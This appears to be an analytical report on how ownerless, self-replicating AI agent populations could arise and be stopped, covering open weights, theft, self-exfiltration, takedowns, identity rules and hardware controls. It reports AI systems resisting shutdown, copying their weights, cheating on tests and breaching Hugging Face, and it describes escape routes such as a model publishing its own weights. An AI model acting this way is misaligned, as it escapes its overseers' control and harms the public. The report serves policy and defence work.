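A model might also steal its own weights without being told to. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, gives a hypothetical example. After a routine change to its training, an agent inside an AI company begins to favour its own survival. Over several weeks it obtains more computing power through requests that look legitimate. It uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud service.

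Nobody has reported such a case outside an experiment. Air and colleagues' study of self-replication cites tests from 2024 in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that a developer would replace them. The study also describes RepliBench, which tests exfiltration, obtaining resources, installing the model elsewhere and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, did well in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, given ten tries at each. The tests scored each step separately, so a high score does not mean the model could escape from a real company.

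Companies now give replication less weight in their own safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic initially treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate is no longer enough by itself to delay its release.

The strongest evidence about motive concerns cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied whether agents could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, running without authorisation. It found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces this to training that rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking test, because they expected to find the solutions there.

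An agent that cheats at a task will not necessarily try to keep itself running afterwards. But Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that an agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to preserve its money, credentials, computing power and copies of itself, because losing them would hinder that objective. Agents may also get better at avoiding shutdown. METR expects the "plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the coming months", in a passage quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

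Copying its weights might not get an agent what it wants. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, points out that an agent's goals may concern only itself. If an agent wants its current instance to continue, another instance on a distant server doesn't help. The paper also describes a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. The paper takes this as a sign that some models care about their copies. If so, such a model might have a reason to copy itself, but it might also resist shutdown less once the copy existed.

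### Why open weights would attract more attempts

Many people already hold open weights and run them on modest hardware. Internet scans found more than 175,000 exposed Ollama machines, and the most successful open model in the Palisade study ran on one rented A100. A person who wants to start a population can also rent a second machine, so the agent only has to install a working copy there and doesn't have to hack it. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, replicated itself in 70 percent of attempts when it already had access to the target.

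Ball has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who say they intend to release swarms of ownerless agents that pay their own way. Some think of it as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. Ball does not give names or a number, and people may announce such plans without carrying them out. But anyone who did carry them out could use an open model immediately, without having to steal weights from an AI company.

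Thieves would usually have less reason to give up control of their agents. A stolen model is valuable partly because few other people have it. If the thief released agents with copies of the weights, rivals could capture the copies, and the developer could learn of the theft. States are probably the groups best able to steal a leading model, and they would want to direct their agents and could pay for the hardware indefinitely.

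A thief could still lose control of the weights. In the scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), China steals an American model called Agent-2 and uses it for autonomous cyberwarfare. Some instances rent machines from cloud companies. One company notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run programs with very high memory use, and someone there extracts the weights and sells access to them. Other people persuade instances to hand over their weights. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run the model.

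This is fiction, but it describes a real weakness in a thief's position. If an agent runs its own weights on a rented machine, the machine's owner may be able to copy them. *The Closing Window* suggests that authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a small group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

Developers of open models may not know whether a release could start a population of ownerless agents. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to testing for the particular risks of open weights. Of the 37 model families it reviews, released between 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four standards, and most met none.

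### Mixed routes

Some routes combine a closed model's abilities with open weights. In the simplest, a closed model installs an open one, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the Palisade study. The researchers had stored the open weights on the machine where the agent started, but in some runs the agent worked out that the model was public and, without being prompted to, downloaded it from Hugging Face instead. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

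An agent that has reached the internet could therefore set up a successor on an open-weight model without copying its own weights. It would need to send only its notes and harness, which might take up a few megabytes, compared with terabytes for its weights. The developer's controls on the agent's weights would not prevent this, because the successor would use weights from a public website. The successor would be less capable and might behave differently, but it could continue to follow the same instructions.

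Goedecke proposes a route in which *a closed model publishes itself*:

1. A model inside an AI company gets access to its own weights, which he considers probably the hardest step.
2. It uploads them and announces a new open model from an invented company, perhaps with a website and social media account.
3. Inference hosts compete to offer the model, and people connect it to their harnesses.
4. The real developer recognises the model, but too late to recall the copies.

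This would solve the hardware problem, because other people would pay to run the model. Goedecke notes that an unknown company might not seem very suspicious, since DeepSeek was also little known before its first open release. However, his route would not produce an ownerless population by itself, because most of the new agents would have owners who gave them ordinary work, and none would have any memory of the escape. Hosts could also stop serving the model if its developer proved where it came from. The lasting effect would be that a closed model had become an open one, which people could use to start ownerless agents.

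A company can make some of a closed model's abilities public without stealing its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called *distillation*, and publishing that model. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that Chinese companies were using third-party routers to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work. If much of it came from distillation, better protection for weights would do little to keep the same abilities from reaching the public.

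### A comparison with invented numbers

A founding event is the start of a population that lasts. The expected number of founding events a year from one origin is

$$F = A \times s$$

where $A$ is the number of attempts a year and $s$ is the chance that an attempt produces a lasting population. Nobody has measured either number, so every value below is invented.

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year with open weights. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone steals a leading model, and a 10 percent chance that a theft leads to an attempt to start an ownerless population. Stolen weights then produce $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$ attempts a year, or one every 200 years. Theft is the likelier source only if

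$$0.005 \times s_{\text{stolen}} > 100 \times s_{\text{open}}$$

which means that an attempt with stolen weights must be more than 20,000 times as likely to last.

Stolen weights can be the likelier start only if an open-weight attempt has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting, because $s_{\text{stolen}}$ cannot exceed 1. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, open weights produce one founding event every ten years on average, while stolen weights would produce one every 200 years even if every attempt succeeded.

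The table changes one assumption at a time. The two sources are equal if an attempt with closed weights is X times as likely to last as one with open weights, where X is the number in the last column.

| Assumption | Open-weight attempts a year | Attempts with stolen or escaped weights a year | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 100 | 0.005 | 20,000 |
| Only five people a year try with open weights | 5 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
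| A theft every two years, and each leads to an attempt | 100 | 0.5 | 200 |
| One theft in five leaks to the public, and each leak leads to 100 attempts | 100 | About 1 | About 100 |
| One model a year exfiltrates itself | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Ten models a year exfiltrate themselves | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Self-exfiltration changes the result so much because every escape counts as an attempt, since a model that has copied itself out has already begun to replicate, whereas a thief may lock the weights away. If an escaped model had a 20 percent chance of lasting and an open-weight attempt still had a 0.1 percent chance, one escape a year would make self-exfiltration twice as likely a source as open weights.

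One escape a year is far above the public record, which contains no confirmed case. There are also almost no recorded attempts with open weights outside laboratories, so 100 a year could be much too high. Still, it is easier to see how the number of attempts could grow. That would take only more people with a graphics card and a willingness to try, while frequent escapes would require companies to keep failing to secure their most valuable files.

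The attempts with open weights are not independent, because they all rely on the same few models. If none of those models can sustain a population, every attempt will fail. Suppose closed models become able to sustain a population six months before open ones do. During those months, only stolen or escaped weights could start one. With the starting numbers, theft has at most a 0.25 percent chance of starting a population in that time. If one model escapes each year and has a 10 percent chance of lasting, escape has about a 5 percent chance.

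After the six-month lag, open weights would start populations at the same rate as these escapes, because 100 attempts with a 0.1 percent chance of success each would start as many populations on average as one attempt with a 10 percent chance. The head start would make an escaped model the more likely source of the *first* population, and a longer lag would increase this advantage. For example, if China stopped its companies from publishing their best models, open models might stay below the necessary level for years after closed ones passed it.

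### The likeliest source may not be the most dangerous

A population based on a small open model might do little more than send spam and look for cheap hardware. *The Closing Window* likewise says that some agents able to replicate and adapt might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm. Agents running a stolen leading model could break into better-defended systems and might be harder to remove.

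Multiplying the rate of founding events by the harm one population does shows how this can change the ranking. The numbers are again invented: one escape every ten years, and a 20 percent chance of lasting for stolen weights, because a thief can supply money and hardware.

| Origin | Founding events a year | Harm from one population | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
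| Theft | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Self-exfiltration | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

In this example, theft is one hundredth as likely a source as open weights, but it causes as much expected harm. Self-exfiltration causes ten times as much expected harm, although it is a tenth as likely. A company that protects its weights well may therefore prevent a large share of the harm without much reducing the number of ownerless populations.

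Assuming that a stolen model does 100 times as much harm is generous if open models catch up within months, because its advantage over defenders and other agents would soon shrink. The advantage could last longer if the agents improved themselves. Clymer and colleagues warn that self-exfiltrated agents could be "like ticking time bombs" that become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement. But training takes a lot of computing power, and a population that struggled to pay for inference would have little to spare.

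Ånestrand's scenario also distinguishes the likeliest source from the most dangerous one. The first wave comes from an open release in mid-2026 and reaches about 100,000 instances by November, only 3 percent of them with destructive goals. The stolen Agent-2 then replaces most of these, and the population grows to about a million. The greatest danger comes in October 2027, when a much stronger model escapes from its developer. This timing already looks too early, because nobody had confirmed a population of even a small size by the end of October 2026. Many of the scenario's "rogue" agents still send their earnings to the people who launched them, so they have owners in the sense used here.

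Investigators may not know which kind of population they are dealing with. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face determined in July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but did not know which model the system used. OpenAI then said the models were its own. If the agents had run on downloaded or stolen weights, no developer would have had records of their requests.

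## Who could still stop an agent that has no model provider?

Anyone who controls the machine an agent runs on can stop it. Other parties can take away its internet connection, money or accounts, which may leave it running but unable to do much. But they have to notice the agent first, and a self-hosted agent has no model provider that might check its requests for abuse.

Suppose the email agent described earlier runs its own copy of the weights and its owner has disappeared. The table lists who could still act against it. The times are rough estimates, counted from when someone discovers the agent.

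| Party | What it can see | What it can withdraw | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | Running programs, stored files and electricity use | The machine | Seconds |
| Company that rents out the server | The customer's account, payments, processor use and traffic | The server and its disk | Minutes after a decision, but perhaps days to review a complaint |
| Internet provider | Which addresses the machine contacts and how much data it sends | The connection | Minutes after a decision |
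| Domain registrar | Who registered the domain name and how they paid | The name | Hours to two days, because other computers store old addresses |
| Bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange | Payments and usually the account holder's identity | The account | Immediately for new payments |
| Email company and other sites | What the account does on that site | The account | Seconds after a decision |
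| Police and courts | Whatever the other parties have to disclose | Anything the other parties can withdraw, within their jurisdiction | Days to years |

The company that rents out the server is best placed to stop the agent, because it has the customer's billing details and can shut the server down. However, it has little reason to inspect a customer who pays on time and draws no complaints. If the agent runs on a hacked machine, the machine's owner could unplug it but may not know the agent is there.

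An internet provider can usually see that a machine is busy, but not what it is doing, because most traffic is encrypted. Losing a domain name matters only if people use it to reach the agent. The email agent would stop receiving customers' messages, but an agent that looks for work on other people's sites may not need a domain.

Cutting off an agent's payments stops it more slowly than the table suggests, because the agent keeps running until its server's paid period ends. Payment companies may still have the most influence over an agent that moves between machines, since it has to pay for each new one. Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal duties to an agent's funds so that a court could freeze or seize them even if it could not identify an owner. This would work for funds held at an exchange or in a stablecoin, but no company can freeze bitcoin in a wallet that only the agent controls.

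Sites can make accounts expire by default. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the security executive Jim Sherlock recommends giving agents credentials that work only for a limited time. If the firm that owned the email agent had to renew the agent's mailbox password every week, the agent would lose access within a week of the firm's disappearance, unless the agent could renew the password itself.

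Courts can order any of these companies to act, but only if the company is within their reach. The AI Kill Switch Act would not change this much. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would send its orders to the company that operates the AI system and could not shut the system down itself, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. An AI system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights could trigger an order. If the system had already copied the weights to a stranger's server, the copy would keep running even if the company fully complied. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

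### The Emotet takedown

Police have removed unwanted software from large numbers of machines before. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely, and Emotet was one of the largest. It spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Emotet appears as malware that steals bank logins |
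| August 2018 | German investigators open a case |
| April 2020 to January 2021 | Emotet infects more than 1.6 million computers, according to the US Justice Department |
| 27 January 2021 | Europol announces that authorities from eight countries have taken control of Emotet's servers |
| 25 April 2021 | A file that police sent to the infected computers removes Emotet from them |
| November 2021 | Another botnet, TrickBot, begins installing a new version of Emotet |
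| March 2022 | Black Lotus Labs, a security research group, counts about 130,000 infected computers |

Police could remove Emotet from 1.6 million infected computers without visiting them. Each computer regularly contacted one of several hundred servers for instructions, so whoever controlled the servers controlled the botnet. Police replaced the criminals' instructions with their own and used Emotet's update system to deliver the file that removed the malware.

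The takedown was quick, but the investigation before it lasted almost two and a half years. Emotet was back in less than ten months, though much smaller (the two counts cover different periods and are not strictly comparable). Its return suggests police had not caught everyone who had the code and wanted to use it. Anyone who kept the weights and harness of an agent population could restart it in the same way.

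### Where the comparison fails

A capable model needs far more computing power than ordinary malware such as Emotet, which could run unnoticed on an office computer. Even a 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 17 gigabytes, and few office computers have a graphics card that can hold it. If an agent did take over such a card, the owner might notice the noise, the heat or the slow performance.

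The largest open models are even harder to hide. Kimi K3 would need about 16 H200 processors. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw about 11 kilowatts in total, roughly as much as nine average American homes. Few buildings outside data centres have that hardware, so investigators would have far fewer places to search.

Computing power also costs money unless the agent steals it. At the rental prices assumed earlier, 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model would cost about $36,000 a month, and 100 copies of Kimi K3 would cost about $3.5 million. A population of agents that rents its servers would shrink as soon as it could no longer pay for them. Emotet ran on computers that its victims paid for, so cutting off its operators' income would not have stopped the infected machines. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, calls the cost of computing the only limit on replication that is intrinsic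 to AI, and expects that people will have to create most of the others.

In another respect, agents could be harder to remove than Emotet. A computer infected with Emotet waited for instructions from a server, but an agent with its own model can decide what to do next. If the agents share no server, police have no central machine to seize and no update system to use. They would have to find the copies one by one, unless the copies shared a wallet or sent their requests to a few machines with suitable processors, as in the worm study's design.

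Defenders might be able to exploit an agent's weaknesses. *Agents of Chaos* reports that a stranger copied the display name of an agent's owner and persuaded the agent to delete its memory and settings. Investigators could download the open weights that a population of rogue agents runs on and practise such tricks privately. Nobody has publicly tried this against a real population, and an agent with a backup could recover.

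### When some hosts never act

Suppose an agent population has 100 instances, that it grows by 10 percent a day, and that hosts remove 15 percent a day. If $g$ is the growth rate and $r$ the removal rate, the number left after $t$ days is

$$N(t) = 100\,e^{(g-r)t} = 100\,e^{-0.05t}$$

This population halves about every 14 days. But if 10 of the 100 instances are with hosts that never act on complaints, those 10 double about every 7 days. The table assumes that each new copy stays with the same kind of host as the instance that started it.

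| Day | Instances with hosts that act | Instances with hosts that never act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 55 | 27 | 82 |
| 20 | 33 | 74 | 107 |
| 30 | 20 | 201 | 221 |
| 40 | 12 | 546 | 558 |

The total falls for the first ten days, so the takedown seems to be working, but by day 19 it is back to 100. Faster removal by the cooperative hosts would hardly help. Even if they removed all 90 of their instances on the first day, the other 10 would grow to 100 by day 23, a delay of only about four days.

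Defenders would do better to concentrate on the uncooperative hosts, which they could ask the networks linking those hosts to the internet to disconnect. In November 2008, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian host that served several spam botnets, and The Washington Post reported that spam worldwide fell by more than half. Spam volumes recovered within months as the spammers found other hosts.

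Real growth would not stay at 10 percent a day for long, even on a host that refuses to help defenders, because the host has a limited number of processors. If it had room for 50 instances, the population would stop growing at 50 until the agents found another uncooperative host. Freezing the agents' money could also stop them from renting new servers.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control by cloud companies, platforms and governments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents. The example supports their view that such agents can exist despite these controls, but a population of 50 may be much less dangerous than one of 5,000.

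### Should lawful agents without owners be allowed?

Ball does not want to stop every ownerless agent. He proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier, much as an American child receives a Social Security number, so that other people can trace what it does to someone responsible. The identifier would work differently for three groups:

- *People* would have identifiers too, but could still speak anonymously online. A site might learn that an account belongs to a human without learning which one.
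- *Agents with owners* would in many cases have to show whom they act for when they contact a business or order a product.
- *Agents without owners* could trade as long as they obeyed the law. If one committed crimes, companies would refuse to deal with it and its assets would be frozen.

Ball would also bar ownerless agents from some activities in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers. He argues against a full ban because it would leave these agents no lawful way to earn money and so push them towards crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which he thinks worsened many of the drug trade's problems.

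One argument for prohibition is that it is hard to tell a lawful agent from a dangerous one before it does harm. Under Ball's system, an agent could build up money and copies through lawful work and turn to crime later. A ban would also be simpler for hosting companies, which could switch off a server with no owner behind it without investigating whether the agent had broken any other law.

Prohibition would also make it harder for people to escape blame by releasing an agent and walking away. Qu and colleagues warn that giving agents full legal personhood could similarly let people use them to avoid liability. They prefer a limited legal status that would let courts fine an agent or require it to carry insurance. People who did much to make the agent's deployment possible, or who benefited from it, could still be liable.

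Ball's argument depends on lawful work being worth more to an agent than crime, but his own forecast makes this doubtful. He expects competition to push pay for online gig work down until agents earn only enough to keep running, while crime can pay much better. An agent with almost no savings would lose little if someone froze its assets. It would still lose access to lawful customers and servers, so the threat of losing them would matter most if few hosts accepted agents without identifiers.

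A blacklisted agent might also register again. If an agent makes $5,000 from fraud before anyone blacklists it, and a new identifier costs $10, blacklisting would barely affect its profits. The agent would lose money only if each new identifier required a deposit of more than $5,000, which an honest agent earning $200 a week could not afford.

Ball suggests that identifiers could instead belong to a model or model family, so that crimes by some agents would count against every ownerless agent using the same model. He thinks this would give AI agents that do research a reason to align future models well. The scheme would work badly for open-weight models, because someone could retrain Kimi K3 to commit fraud, and the fraud would count against lawful agents using the original model. The fraudster could also claim to be using a different model, which would be hard to disprove without access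 to the machine.

A ban would be similarly hard to enforce, since an agent can evade either system by hiding that it has no owner. In both cases, companies would need a reliable way to check whether a person is responsible for an agent. Ball says nobody is close to building one and doubts that the US government could lead the work successfully.

### Identity checks for buyers of computing power

Ball thinks people should not be able to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. A self-hosted agent avoids identity checks at inference hosts, but it still needs hardware, so a check at the company that rents out the servers would reach it.

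In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities. According to *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a statement from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, the companies would have had to find out which customers were foreign. They would then have recorded those customers' names, addresses, card numbers, cryptocurrency wallets, and the internet address and time of each login. These records could help investigators connect several servers to one wallet. CDT supported the goal but objected to the amount of data collected and to rules that would make companies disclose some of it without a subpoena.

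The proposal also called for reports on foreign customers who might be training a large AI model with dangerous capabilities. An agent that only ran a downloaded model would not have triggered such a report, because running a model is not training it.

A newer US rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It aims to stop companies from avoiding chip export restrictions by renting processors in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is based in China or another listed country, or whose ultimate parent is.

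The rule also requires checks on customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the government expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve this before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre starts using them for such a customer.

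These checks would catch few ownerless agents. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 processors. That is enough for about 46 copies of Kimi K3, or at least 750 copies of a model that fits on one processor, so an agent population could grow quite large before reaching the threshold. The rule also concerns where a customer's headquarters are, and an agent without an owner has none. Still, a data centre that asked every large customer for ownership records might find one that could not supply any.

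A spending threshold would work better against large models than small ones. If cloud companies had to identify anyone who spent more than $5,000 a month, a hundred small agents with separate accounts would all stay below the threshold. One copy of Kimi K3 costs about $35,000 and needs its 16 processors to work together, so an agent could not easily divide the bill among many accounts.

### Controls built into hardware

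NVIDIA announced a hardware-based control called Sentry in September 2026. It runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic, so an agent that takes over the main computer should not be able to disable it. NVIDIA (2026) describes how it works:

1. The agent runs on one processor and sends its requests to a model elsewhere. BlueField-4 sits on the only path between them.
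2. A gateway decrypts each request and compares it with rules about which models, tools and data the agent may use.
3. A separate program inspects the memory of the agent's environment and checks whether it is running approved software.
4. If Sentry detects a violation, it can isolate the agent within milliseconds. It also keeps records that the agent cannot secretly alter.

OpenAI's Control Room also blocks an agent's access to its model, but takes up to 35 seconds. NVIDIA's figure probably covers only the time after Sentry has detected a problem, which may be the easier part. Schilling (2026) treats reliable detection as an open question in *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* and points out that the operator sets the rules. There appears to be no public independent test of Sentry, and NVIDIA profits from selling the hardware Sentry requires.

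According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Sentry is part of a reference design, a plan other companies can follow when building their systems. A cloud company could use Sentry to supervise its own agents or those of customers who want this protection. Sentry would be harder to impose on a customer who rents a whole server and installs private software, because the gateway has to decrypt the customer's traffic.

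Sentry would also have less traffic to inspect if the model and harness ran on the same machine, since requests between them would not have to cross the network. Its memory inspection might still help, but only if the company knew what software to expect. An agent abandoned on a home computer with a gaming card would have no BlueField-4 processor monitoring it.
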